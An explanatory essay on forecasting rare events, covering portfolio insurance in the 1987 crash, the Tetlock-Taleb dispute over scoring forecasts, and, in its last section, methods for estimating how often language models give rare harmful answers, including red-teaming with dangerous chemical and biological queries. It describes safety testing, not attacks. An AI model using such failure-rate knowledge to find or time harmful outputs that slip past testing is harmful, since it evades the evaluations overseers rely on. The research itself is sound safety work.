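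One simple rule of this type keeps three times the "cushion" in shares, where the cushion is the portfolio's value above a floor the investor wants to protect. A fund with $100 million and a floor of $80 million has a cushion of $20 million, so it holds $60 million in shares. If shares fall 10%, the fund loses $6 million, which reduces the cushion to $14 million and the target for shares to $42 million. The fund still holds $54 million in shares, so it sells $12 million. A single fund can do this without trouble. If funds worth $50 billion follow the same rule, a 10% fall leads to $6 billion of sales, and the protection works only if somebody wants to buy that much at close to the last price.

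On Wednesday, 14 October, the week before the crash, investors received two pieces of ordinary bad news: a bill in Congress to remove tax benefits for financing mergers, and a larger trade deficit than they had expected. By Friday evening the S&P 500 index was down more than 9% for the week. Portfolio insurers still had a backlog of sales to make because they ran their models only from time to time and traded in batches.

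On Monday morning, sell orders so outnumbered buy orders that by 10 o'clock, 95 stocks in the S&P 500, which made up 30% of its value, had not started trading. The published index still used their old prices, while the futures market had opened on time and was falling. Traders who profit from price gaps between the two markets sold shares, then found they had sold for far less than they expected. When the insurers' models showed that they should sell more, they sold both futures and shares. The trading systems couldn't handle the volume, and the New York exchange reported some trades more than an hour late. The S&P 500 lost about 20% that day, and futures on it lost 29%.

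*Stock Market Crashes* (1993), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, describes the "Cascade Theory", which attributes the crash to portfolio insurance and related trading, as perhaps the most widely held view. Some of the evidence for it is good. The ten largest sellers, many of them portfolio insurers, accounted for half of the futures volume, excluding professional market makers. On Tuesday, the Chicago exchanges suspended trading in index futures and options around midday, and shares in New York began to recover. When futures trading resumed just after 1 pm, shares fell again. This sequence is close to an experiment, but other things changed in the same hours, including companies announcing share buybacks.

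Portfolio insurers probably made the crash much worse, but they don't account for all of it. According to the official inquiry, three of them sold just under $2 billion of shares in the stock market, out of $21 billion traded, so others made most of the trades. The Tokyo market also fell more than 13% overnight, which sales by insurers in New York and Chicago can explain only indirectly.

### Traders read the forecast

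Publishing a forecast of market risk can change that risk, because the people who read the forecast also make the trades that move prices, whereas an avalanche forecast has no effect on the strength of the snow.

Carlson reports that on the Friday before the 1987 crash, some aggressive institutions worked out that the portfolio insurers would have to sell, and sold first. Their prediction was sound, and acting on it brought the fall forward. A trusted forecast that the market would crash next Thursday would have the same effect, since few people would wait until Thursday to sell. It could instead prevent the crash if enough investors reduced their debts in time. Either way the forecast would be wrong, which makes a market forecaster's skill much harder to measure than that of the Swiss avalanche service.

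Risk models can fail when the market changes after the period their data covers. A model fitted to prices from the 1970s contained no information about the effects of portfolio insurance, because hardly anyone used it then. Once many investors had adopted it, the market was different from the one in the data, and adding more prices from before its adoption would not have corrected the model.

### Warnings with and without a date

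Several commentators warned before the 1987 crash that shares were overvalued, since prices had risen faster than earnings. On 12 October, a week before Black Monday, the *Wall Street Journal* reported concerns that portfolio insurance "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks" in a falling market. This warning described the mechanism correctly but gave no date, and the newspaper could have printed it a year earlier.

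A warning of this kind is of little use to a trader, who may lose more by selling a year too early than by staying in. It is much more useful to an exchange, which can buy larger order systems without knowing when a rout will come. The systems that failed on 19 October would have been too small for any rout.

In 2002, Danielsson and Shin described how shocks grow inside financial markets, but they did not name mortgages as the source of the next crisis or give a year. The losses of 2007 were a warning. By 24 March 2008, Dowd and colleagues could list massive losses at Bear Stearns, UBS, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup, and they mentioned rumours of more to come. Their list was not a forecast, but it shows how much was already public less than six months before Lehman Brothers went bankrupt. Investors did not know which bank would fail next, when it would fail, or how far the failure would spread.

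Sornette holds that the largest crashes are dragon-kings, so people can estimate when they will come. He accepts that the Dow's daily returns contain no outliers, but he thinks daily returns are the wrong thing to measure. A one-day fall of 10% in the Nasdaq index happens about once in four years, or one trading day in 1,000. If the days were independent, three such falls in a row would have a probability of one in a billion and would happen about once in 4 million years. Yet several falls of 30% or more have occurred in recent decades. He concludes that large losses briefly become dependent on one another in a crash, and that measuring each day separately hides this dependence.

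*Critical Market Crashes* breaks the Dow's fall in October 1987 into four successive daily losses of 3.8%, 2.4%, 4.6% and 22.6%, for a total of 30.7%. Of the Dow's 14 largest falls of the twentieth century, nine lasted four days or more and only three ended within two days.

The runs are good evidence that daily returns are not independent, but weaker evidence of a separate mechanism. Volatility also clusters in ordinary times, so a large loss today makes another large move tomorrow more likely, whether or not a bubble came first. Janczura and Weron dispute the label for a related reason. They found that Nasdaq falls count as outliers under one fitted curve but not under another.

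The forecasts themselves rely on the shape of the price curve before a crash. In a bubble, people buy because others are buying, so the growth rate itself keeps rising. The simplest form of Sornette's model, the log-periodic power law, is

ln p(t) = A − B × (t_c − t)^m,

where p is the price, t_c is the critical time at which a crash becomes most likely, and m lies between 0 and 1. The full version adds oscillations that speed up as t_c approaches. If m is 0.5 and the price is rising at 2% a month sixteen months before t_c, it rises at 4% a month four months before and at 8% one month before. An analyst fits the curve to recent prices and reads off t_c.

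A curve with many adjustable parameters will fit many rising markets, so a good fit to prices before the 1987 crash, made afterwards, shows only that the shape is possible. Some forecasts will also be right by luck. In a market that crashes once in ten years, a forecaster who picks a three-month window at random has a 2.5% chance of being right, and can expect one success from forty such forecasts for different markets. The test therefore has to count every forecast, including forgotten ones, with its window and definition of a crash fixed in advance.

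Resolving the dispute over outliers would not replace such a test. A rising growth rate might give some warning of crashes even if they all lay exactly on the power law, and the fitted date could be wrong even if they were all dragon-kings. Sornette has shown that crashes have more structure than independent daily returns would produce, but the claim that his curve can date them needs different evidence.

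### Systems that sell together

The portfolio insurers of 1987 were people who used similar computer models, and their selling lowered prices, which triggered more selling. If more funds hand their trading to AI systems, the same loop could run faster, with no person there to hesitate. Whether that happens depends mostly on how similar the systems are.

Suppose each of 100 trading systems sells heavily on 5% of days. If they act independently, about five sell on a typical day, and twenty or more sell together about once in 10 million days. If all 100 have learned the same signals from the same data, they all sell together on one day in 20. The average amount of selling is the same in both cases, so a regulator who looked only at averages, or at each system separately, would see no difference.

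Real AI trading systems would fall somewhere between all trading alike and all trading differently, and their behavior in calm markets is a poor guide to where. The portfolio insurers were dangerous because they all sold when prices fell, but prices had mostly risen before October 1987, so their earlier trading gave little sign of the danger. AI systems might also make markets safer if some of them learned to buy when others were forced to sell. The 1987 crash makes it plausible that AI systems could sell together, but it involved one known rule. Systems that learn their own rules may be more varied or more alike than the portfolio insurers were, and their owners may not know which.

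In a February 2026 interview, Taleb said that a narrow group of AI-linked stocks had driven much of the market's rise, leaving the broad indexes vulnerable (Kniazhevich, 2026). "Tail-risk across sectors is structurally underpriced," he said. He expected a large fall rather than a small correction, but thought the rally might continue in the near term and gave no date. Taleb is a scientific adviser to Universa Investments, which sells protection against market crashes and hosted the event where he spoke, so he has an interest in persuading investors that such protection is cheap.

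Taleb's claim could still be true, but it is hard to test from ordinary experience. If protection costs 1% of a portfolio each year and pays out 20% of the portfolio in a crash, the price is fair when the chance of a crash is 5% a year. Taleb would have to believe the chance is higher, perhaps 10%. The probability of a decade without a crash is 60% if the annual chance is 5%, and 35% if it is 10%, so such a decade would be only weak evidence against him.

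### 1987 and 2008 as black swans

The possibility of both the 1987 and 2008 crashes appeared in models or newspaper articles. An article published on 12 October 1987 described in advance the rout that followed, and a cubic law fitted to the Dow allows for a fall of that size. But portfolio insurers' models left out the crucial effect of the insurers' own sales. Before 2008, bankers knew that borrowers could default, but their models mostly left out the possibility that house prices would fall in many states at once and that many banks holding the same bonds would be forced to sell.

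A bell curve gave Black Monday a probability of practically zero, and Goldman's models did the same for the days that Viniar described. Under the cubic law, a day like Black Monday has about a 1 in 250 chance of happening each year, a risk that a pension fund with a horizon of several decades has to take seriously.

The portfolio insurers were best placed to foresee the 1987 crash, since they could have added up the assets under their programs and worked out how much a 10% fall would oblige them all to sell. Citigroup's finance chief blamed unforeseen events for its losses in 2007, but one commentator, whom Dowd and colleagues quote, replied that the bank had spent five years packaging the debts of "people who weren't going to repay". Both crashes were grey swans for the institutions at their centre. A pension fund that had bought portfolio insurance had more reason to be surprised in 1987,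 because it believed it had paid for protection against this kind of fall.

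## What a best-guess forecast is worth when a system is partly predictable

A pension fund deciding whether to buy protection against a crash needs an estimate of the odds, but nobody can calculate them exactly. The fund has to rely on a best-guess forecast, a probability or range based on incomplete knowledge and revised as evidence arrives. Psychologists have found that some people make such forecasts much better than others, at least when the outcome is known within months. Taleb thinks this skill has little bearing on disasters, and he has argued about it for years with Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who ran the best-known experiments.

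### From a base rate to a forecast

In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (2019), Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues describe how they trained volunteers to forecast political events. The volunteers learned to look first at reference classes, or groups of similar past cases, and only then at the details of the current case. In a hypothetical case, a volunteer asked whether a new ceasefire will hold for three months would look at similar past ceasefires before considering the details of this one.

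1. **Base rate.** Of 60 comparable ceasefires, 30 held for three months. The starting probability is 50%, or odds of 1 to 1.
2. **Adjustment.** Both armies have pulled back their heavy guns. If armies did this twice as often in ceasefires that held as in ones that failed, the odds double to 2 to 1, or 67%.
3. **Pooling.** Three forecasters work separately and arrive at 60%, 70% and 80%, which are odds of 1.5, 2.33 and 4. The cube root of the product of these odds is 2.41, or 71%.
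4. **Extremizing.** The pooled odds are raised to a power, here 1.5, which gives 3.74, or 79%.
5. **Updating.** A week later, one side shells a town. If shelling is four times as common in ceasefires that fail, the odds drop to a quarter of 3.74, or 48%.

The reason for the fourth step is that each forecaster may have a different piece of evidence that the ceasefire will hold, so the three together know more than their average reflects. Mellers and colleagues estimated the power from data and gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people who had been accurate or had worked hard. They also found that how often people updated their forecasts predicted accuracy better than any other behaviour.

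The first step, choosing a comparison group, takes the most judgement. If the forecaster counts only ceasefires in civil wars, the base rate might be 30%. The forecaster can't tell from the data which group is right, so the training recommended trying several.

Stating a forecast as a number also matters. In 1961, the American joint chiefs of staff gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba a roughly 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". He reportedly took this to mean better than 30%.

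### Scoring a probability

If a forecaster gives a ceasefire a 79% chance of holding and it collapses, the forecast may still have been good, since about one in five such ceasefires should collapse. Researchers therefore score many forecasts and compare the averages.

The most common measure is the Brier score. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, calculate it by taking the gap between forecast and outcome for each possible answer, squaring the gaps and adding them up. An outcome counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens and 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62 if it doesn't. Zero is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who says 50% to every yes-or-no question always gets 0.5. (Some writers count only one of the two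 answers, which halves all these numbers.)

The Brier score is "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best (lowest) average score by stating the probability they believe. If the true probability is p and the forecast is f, the average score is 2p(1 − p) + 2(f − p)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when f equals p. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% averages 0.42, and a forecast of 100% averages 0.60.

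The logarithmic score is also proper. It is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, and lower is again better. A 90% forecast scores 0.11 if it is right and 2.3 if it is wrong. A wrong forecast of 99% scores 4.6, and a wrong forecast of 100% scores infinity, so the forecaster's total stays infinite however good the later forecasts are.

Good calibration means that stated probabilities match how often the events happen, but it is only part of a good score. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Proper scores also reward forecasters for telling wet days from dry ones.

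### The IARPA tournaments

Tetlock's first large study, published in 2005, collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts and found that the experts were overconfident and struggled to beat simple statistical models. More encouraging results came from forecasting tournaments run from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence community. Five university-based groups recruited forecasters and competed to produce the most accurate probabilities for questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's leader by the end of 2011.

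The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the forecasting tournament. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that over the first two years, the project's best method gave the actual outcome a probability above 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. From the second year on, the project put the top 2% of its forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. Their scores didn't slip back towards the average, as they should have if the forecasters had merely been lucky.

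The table gives average Brier scores from the second year, for questions that stayed open at least a month.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Teams with probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained individuals were in its last. On a yes-or-no question, putting 65% on the correct answer scores 0.25, and putting 81% on it scores 0.07. The untrained individuals began close to 0.5, the score for always saying 50%, although the comparison is rough because some questions had more than two answers. Everyone did better as the deadline approached, so a score means little unless one knows how far ahead the forecasts were made.

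Over four years and more than 400 questions, the project's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% below those of IARPA's control group, the rival teams and a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to secret information. *False Dichotomy Alert*, by Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, reports these figures and explains how IARPA chose the questions. Experts picked questions about events they judged to be between 10% and 90% likely. They left out questions that nearly everyone would get right, such as whether a nuclear war would kill more than 100 million people tomorrow. That made sense for comparing forecasters, but it removed nearly every tail event.

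Researchers still argue about what produced the advantage. Tetlock and colleagues credited roughly 10% each to recruiting better forecasters, to training, and to teamwork or markets, and another 35% to pooling forecasts statistically. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in tournaments over four years. But *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, a reanalysis of the first two years, found that the effects of teams and training on underlying ability shrank, vanished or reversed after controlling for other variables. The pooling result is more reliable because researchers can apply two pooling formulas to the same forecasts and compare the scores.

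A forecasting project's best methods were 34.7% more accurate than intelligence analysts' prediction market on 139 questions, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the project. Those forecasts came from a mixture of ordinary forecasters and superforecasters, and no data compare individual superforecasters with individual analysts, so the evidence doesn't support the popular claim that superforecasters beat professional spies by 30%. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review by Arb Research, attributes part of the gap to the different ways of combining forecasts. Few studies compare generalists with experts, and in the best one the review found, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well.

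### Equal odds, unequal losses

In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), Taleb and Tetlock distinguished bets with a yes-or-no payoff from exposures whose payoff varies with the size of the event. They argued that most real exposures are of the second kind, and that black swans and model errors affect these far more than they affect yes-or-no bets.

The public quarrel began during the Covid-19 pandemic, when Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, objected to research groups publishing single numbers for the pandemic's course. The tail exponent for deaths in past pandemics is below 1, so there is no stable average to forecast. They added that people often forecast yes-or-no outcomes because these are easier, and called the use of forecasting tournaments to assess tail risk the "superforecasting" masquerade.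 They granted that the Brier score suits the question of whether losses will pass some threshold, but an insurer needs to know how large the losses will be.

Suppose a firm faces several risks, each with a 1% chance per year of a loss above $10 million. A forecaster who says 1% for each is correct. The following table shows the average loss from each risk when the loss exceeds $10 million. For the power laws, this average is again α/(α − 1) times the $10 million threshold, as Taleb (2020) shows in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*.

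| Tail of the losses | Average loss, if above $10 million | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | $11.5 million | $115,000 |
| Power law, α = 3 | $15 million | $150,000 |
| Power law, α = 1.5 | $30 million | $300,000 |
| Power law, α = 1.1 | $110 million | $1.1 million |

An insurer that charged the same premium for all four would do well on the first and probably go bankrupt on the last. At α = 1 or below, no premium would be enough because the average is infinite. But the first two rows differ only modestly. For daily stock returns, with an exponent of about 3, a good forecast of the probability gives a fair idea of the expected loss. The objection is strongest for pandemics, wars and similar hazards.

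Probability and expected loss can move in opposite directions. If a risk changes from a 2% chance of losing $10 million to a 1% chance of losing $50 million, it becomes half as likely, but the expected loss rises from $200,000 to $500,000. Taleb tells of a trader who infuriated his boss by betting on a fall in the market when he expected a rise. With a 70% chance of a 1% rise and a 30% chance of a 10% fall, the average outcome is a 2.3% fall, so it made sense to expect a rise and bet on a fall.

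A forecaster can therefore be right about an event and still lose money on it. In 2007, Morgan Stanley tried to protect itself against a collapse in real estate before prices had started to decline. Its forecast of a collapse would have earned full marks in a forecasting tournament, but according to Taleb, the bank had arranged its positions so that it would gain from a mild decline and lose heavily in a severe one.

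### The case for better probabilities

Tetlock and colleagues replied in 2022 that the tournaments were never meant to measure tails. IARPA wanted better answers to short-range questions, and the project supplied them. They compared dismissing the work to dismissing vision scientists who improve human eyesight by 30% because people still can't see predators miles away.

Tetlock and colleagues' stronger argument is that people can't decide which dangers to take seriously without judging probabilities. Taleb and his co-authors had conceded that some claims of risk are frivolous, and limited their call for precaution to systemic risks that multiply as they spread. But somebody has to judge whether a particular story about a new crop or a particle collider describes such a risk. If every story counted, anyone who could invent a catastrophe could veto any technology, so people have to judge which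 stories are plausible, whether or not they write down a number. Tetlock and colleagues would prefer that they write one down, so that others can challenge it.

They illustrate the benefit of accuracy with signal detection theory, which describes how well people separate real signals from noise. The hit rate is the share of real threats that set off an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that set one off. Anyone can catch more threats by sounding the alarm on weaker evidence, but this also raises the false alarm rate. A more skilled forecaster can catch the same share of threats with fewer false alarms. The theory's simplest form measures this skill as d′, the number of standard deviations by which real threats look more alarming, on average, than harmless cases. Their illustration uses a d′ of 1 for superforecasters and 0.5 for other forecasters, as rough approximations.

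| Hit rate | False alarm rate, superforecasters | False alarm rate, other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

(A d′ of 0.5 actually implies 69% in the middle row, a small difference.) If an agency reviewed 1,000 alarming claims, 10 of them real, catching 84% of the real ones would mean raising about 495 false alarms with superforecasters and about 663 with other forecasters. The better forecasters would spare it about 168 unnecessary evacuations, bans or investigations, and the agency could still decide how cautious to be.

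The last row of the table supports Taleb's position more than its authors acknowledge. An agency that insists on catching 99% of threats raises about 891 false alarms with superforecasters and 950 with the other forecasters. So skill helps least for the people who most fear missing a threat, who are the people Taleb is advising. The curves are also hypothetical and were drawn for tournament-style questions, where events happen 10% to 90% of the time.

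Tetlock and colleagues concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer. Nobody has tested how rare events must be before the benefit disappears. For tail events, the researchers suggest other tools, such as asking forecasters to assign probabilities to a whole range of outcomes and using the logarithmic score.

### The 2023 rejoinder

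Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, answered with algebra. If X is a loss that can't be negative and K is a threshold, the expected loss from events above K is

K × P(X > K) + ∫ P(X > x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity.

A yes-or-no forecast supplies only the first term, which is the probability times the size of the threshold. For every risk in the insurance table, that term is 1% of $10 million, or $100,000. The second term is $15,000 for the Gaussian and $1 million for the power law with α = 1.1, so nearly all of the difference between them comes from the term that the forecast omits.

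Under a power law, the loss that has probability P of being exceeded is proportional to P^(−1/α). If a forecaster is wrong about P by a factor of 2, the loss is off by a factor of 1.26 when α is 3, but by a factor of 4 when α is 0.5. In a new result, Taleb and colleagues show that a modest error in the probability can accompany an infinite error in the size of the loss, but this depends on letting P come arbitrarily close to zero. If the forecaster can show that P lies between 0.5% and 2%, the loss has limits too, though at α = 0.5 the upper limit is sixteen times the lower.

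A forecaster could reduce this problem by answering more questions. Someone who gives a 1% chance of a loss above $10 million can also state the chance of a loss above $100 million. That chance is practically zero for the Gaussian and about 0.08% for the power law with α = 1.1, so a second question would tell the two apart. Taleb correctly argues in the 2020 paper that matching an open-ended exposure exactly takes an infinite series of bets on such thresholds, but a few well-chosen ones would remove much of the insurer's error. It is hard, though, to find people who can tell 0.08% from zero and to check whether they have.

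The rejoinder is weaker on the usefulness of forecasts. It asks whether refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make a difference in practice. The change would matter only to someone whose precaution costs between 15% and 17% of the loss it prevents, which is a narrow range. Tetlock and colleagues had used an example with a bigger change, in which an American president raises the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10% after intelligence briefings in late 2019. That would change the decision on any precaution costing between 1% and 10% of the loss it prevents.

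Each side also demanded the other's results. Tetlock's side challenged Taleb to publish the performance of his strategies for hedging against crashes. In the rejoinder, Taleb's side called it unscientific to judge a general claim by one track record, but then asked why superforecasters, if they are so good, are not rich. The same objection rules out judging superforecasters by their wealth.

### Why scores fail in the tail

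If forecasters are to state very small probabilities, somebody has to find out who does it well. Suppose one forecaster says 1% and another says 0.1% for the same rare event. For a firm that stands to lose $1 billion, the difference is between an expected loss of $10 million and one of $1 million. Their scores look like this:

| Score | Forecast of 1% | Forecast of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, if nothing happens | 0.0002 | 0.000002 |
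| Brier, if the event happens | 1.960 | 1.996 |
| Logarithmic, if nothing happens | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Logarithmic, if the event happens | 4.6 | 6.9 |

When the event doesn't happen, the Brier scores for forecasts of 1% and 0.1% differ by about 0.0002. The first-week gap between superforecasters and untrained individuals was a thousand times as large. If 1% is correct, the forecaster who says 0.1% does worse in the long run by an average of only 0.00016, the same penalty as for saying 50.9% when the true probability is 50%.

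The logarithmic score separates the two forecasts much better once the event happens. A single occurrence outweighs the advantage that the lower forecast gains over about 250 questions without one. But no scoring formula can make up for a lack of occurrences. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 independent questions without an occurrence to rule out a rate of 1% with 95% confidence, and about 3,000 to rule out 0.1%. IARPA's tournaments included about 500 questions over four years, and experts had chosen those to avoid tail events. Independent questions are also hard to find. Asking whether each of 300 banks will fail this year may amount to little more than asking once whether there will be a banking crisis.

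The extremizing step could do unnoticed harm here. It moves forecasts away from 50%, which helped on questions with middling odds. The power of 1.5 from the ceasefire example would turn a pooled forecast of 1% into 0.1%. This tenfold cut would barely change the Brier score, and researchers would have no justification for it if they had estimated the power from questions in the 10% to 90% range.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that a proper score stops being proper when evaluators apply it only to the cases where disaster struck. Suppose a crisis occurs in 50 of 1,000 cases, and one forecaster always says 5% while another always says 100%. Over all the cases, the first has an average Brier score of 0.095 and the second 1.9, where lower is better. In the 50 crises alone, the first scores 1.8 and the second gets a perfect zero. Journalists who celebrate the few people who predicted a crash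 are also looking only at the disasters, so they will mostly find people who predict crashes every year.

For forecasts that consist of a single number, *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) proposes scoring methods that give more weight to extremes without rewarding exaggeration. Forecasts of a whole distribution are harder to evaluate, because proper scores can miss arbitrarily large differences in tail behaviour, as Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*.

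Suppose a thin-tailed forecast is exactly right, and we alter it so that one outcome in a million comes from a power law with α below 1. The expected loss goes from finite to infinite, but the two forecasts give almost the same probabilities for everything likely to happen in a lifetime, so their ordinary scores will be almost identical. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) extends the proof and argues that there is no gain in using proper scores to judge tails, so it instead checks whether the tail itself is calibrated. This check at least addresses the right question, although it still needs some extreme events.

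### What is left of each case

Taleb is right that the probability of passing a threshold does not give the expected loss, and that treating it as if it did causes the largest errors where the tail is fattest. He is also right that success on questions with middling odds is no evidence of skill at forecasting events with a 0.1% chance. Tetlock now accepts most of this. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes tournaments as poorly suited to forecasting existential risks, because the stakes are extreme and feedback on accuracy is slow. When Tetlock and his co-authors later ran a tournament on such risks, four months of discussion between specialists and superforecasters changed neither group's views much (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

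Probability estimates are useful for the many decisions whose stakes are roughly fixed, so Taleb's conclusion that superforecasting has neither theoretical nor practical benefits does not follow. A government deciding whether to evacuate an embassy before a coup mostly needs to know how likely the coup is, and a skier reading an avalanche danger level mostly needs to know how likely an avalanche is. The tournaments showed that some people are consistently better than others at answering such questions. Tetlock's argument about hidden probabilities also holds. A rule that applies only to plausible catastrophes needs someone to judge which ones are plausible, and that judgment is no more reliable when it isn't called a probability estimate.

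Accurate short-range forecasts are much less certain to help with disasters. Tetlock and colleagues propose using them as early warnings, for example by forecasting small naval clashes that might lead to a war between the United States and China. Suppose forecasters put the chance of a clash this year at 20%, and the chance that a clash leads to war at 0.5%. The chance of war by this route is then 0.1%. If they learn of new deployments and raise the chance of a clash to 30%, the chance of war rises to 0.15%. Forecasters' skill at such revisions can be tested in a tournament. Most of the uncertainty remains, however, because the chance that a clash leads to war might be 0.05% or 5%, and no tournament can check that estimate. A navy could still use the warning to decide when to be careful.

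In the pandemic example, the right decision depends on both the chance of a pandemic and the damage it would do. Suppose that in late 2019 a stock of masks and hospital equipment would have cost 3% of the damage it could prevent. A president who went by the average outcome should have refused it at a 1% chance of a pandemic and bought it at 10%, so the better forecast would have changed the decision. But planners who estimate the damage from recent outbreaks leave out the largest ones. If the true average damage were ten times their estimate, and the stock prevented the same share of it, the stock would cost 0.3% of the damage prevented, and buying it would have made sense even at a 1% chance.

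## Forecasting rare failures of AI models from small tests

Rare failures of AI models should be easier to forecast than pandemics, because a developer can ask a model the same question 10,000 times and count the harmful answers, while no one can rerun late 2019 to count how often a pandemic follows. Forecasting these failures is still difficult because users will ask far more questions than any developer can test.

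If a model gives a harmful answer to one query in a million, a test of 1,000 queries has only a 0.1% chance of producing one. Over a million queries, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or 63%. By the rule of three, a test of 1,000 queries with no harmful answers is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million queries. People send language models billions of queries a day, so even a rate of one in a million would mean thousands of harmful answers daily.

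Safety tests typically use hundreds or thousands of queries. OpenAI also runs its models on prompts that resemble real use to estimate how often they misbehave. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), these simulations also become less precise when the behaviour is rare enough.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually picking each token at random according to probabilities it calculates. The same query can therefore get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a sampled answer to it shows a specified behaviour.

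A failure rate of one in a million can come about in two ways. Every query might have an elicitation probability of one in a million, or one query in a million might always produce a harmful answer while the rest never do. Either way, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure in a million queries. A tester who can measure very small elicitation probabilities would detect the first problem with a single query, but 999 out of 1,000 tests of 1,000 queries each would miss the second. The second is also worse once someone finds the query and shares it.

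Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, asked how often random text of a certain type would lead a model to output a particular token. They used three very small models, set so that a given input always produces the same output. They ran 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

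One group of methods, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the token and then corrects the estimate for the bias this search introduces. The other, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find any such input. Its more elaborate version records the model's internal state on each of the 65,536 inputs and splits each state into two parts. Combining every first part with every second part gives 4.3 billion artificial states, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. This works if the two parts are independent. Importance sampling was the most accurate, and both groups beat ordinary sampling, though a method that only fitted a bell curve barely did.

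Wu and Hilton compared the methods using a score that, unlike the Brier score, works for tiny probabilities. If p is the true probability and q the estimate, the score is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high, however small p is. Wu and Hilton could calculate this score only because they had found the true probabilities by brute force, which nobody can do for wars or pandemics.

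Developers already search for inputs that make their models fail, a practice called red-teaming. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding a failure doesn't show how likely it is. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that their setting is unrealistic, because a developer concerned about a single token could filter it out. The failures that worry people involve whole answers or long series of actions.

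### A line through the ten highest scores

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast such failures in larger models. Their method, developed mostly at the AI company Anthropic, starts from a test in which nothing may have gone wrong:

1. Collect a test set, say 1,000 queries, of the same kind that users will send.
2. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query. This can mean sampling many answers and counting. If the behaviour is one specific sentence, the tester can multiply the model's probabilities for its tokens instead, which takes a single run even when p is one in a billion.
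3. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score has no upper or lower limit, so a line drawn through scores can never lead to a probability above 1.
4. Take the ten highest scores. The highest of 1,000 marks the level that roughly one query in 1,000 exceeds, and the tenth highest marks the level for one in 100. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries with a score above ψ.
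5. For a deployment of n queries, find the score at which the line gives S = 1/n, and convert it back with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)). This is the forecast for the worst query.

In the hypothetical example below, the test covers the first two rows and the line supplies the rest.

| Share of queries at least this risky | Score ψ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −3.03 | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.63 | 1 in a million |
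| 1 in 10,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.81 | 1 in 460 |
| 1 in a million | −1.41 | 1 in 60 |

The score rises by the same amount in each row, so the exponent of p shrinks by a third each time, from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴. Sampling one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly produce no failures, yet the worst of a million queries would produce a failure once in every 60 attempts.

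The straight line comes from extreme value theory. In terms of the flood example, Jones and colleagues assume that the shape ξ is zero on the scale of the score. They support this by analogy to how regularly language models improve with more training, and by noting that the largest values from many distributions behave this way. If the assumption is true, it removes the uncertainty about shape that made the 1,000-year flood so hard to estimate. The slope is still uncertain because ten points determine it only loosely. If the true score rose by a third more per row, the figure for one query in 100,000 would be about 1 in 110 instead of 1 in 460. If it rose by a third less, the figure would be about 1 in 3,100.

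### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information across 19 topics. They had one model write 100,000 queries per topic, used 100 to 1,000 of them as the test, and forecast how bad the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Two 2024 versions of Anthropic's Claude and their base models answered the queries.

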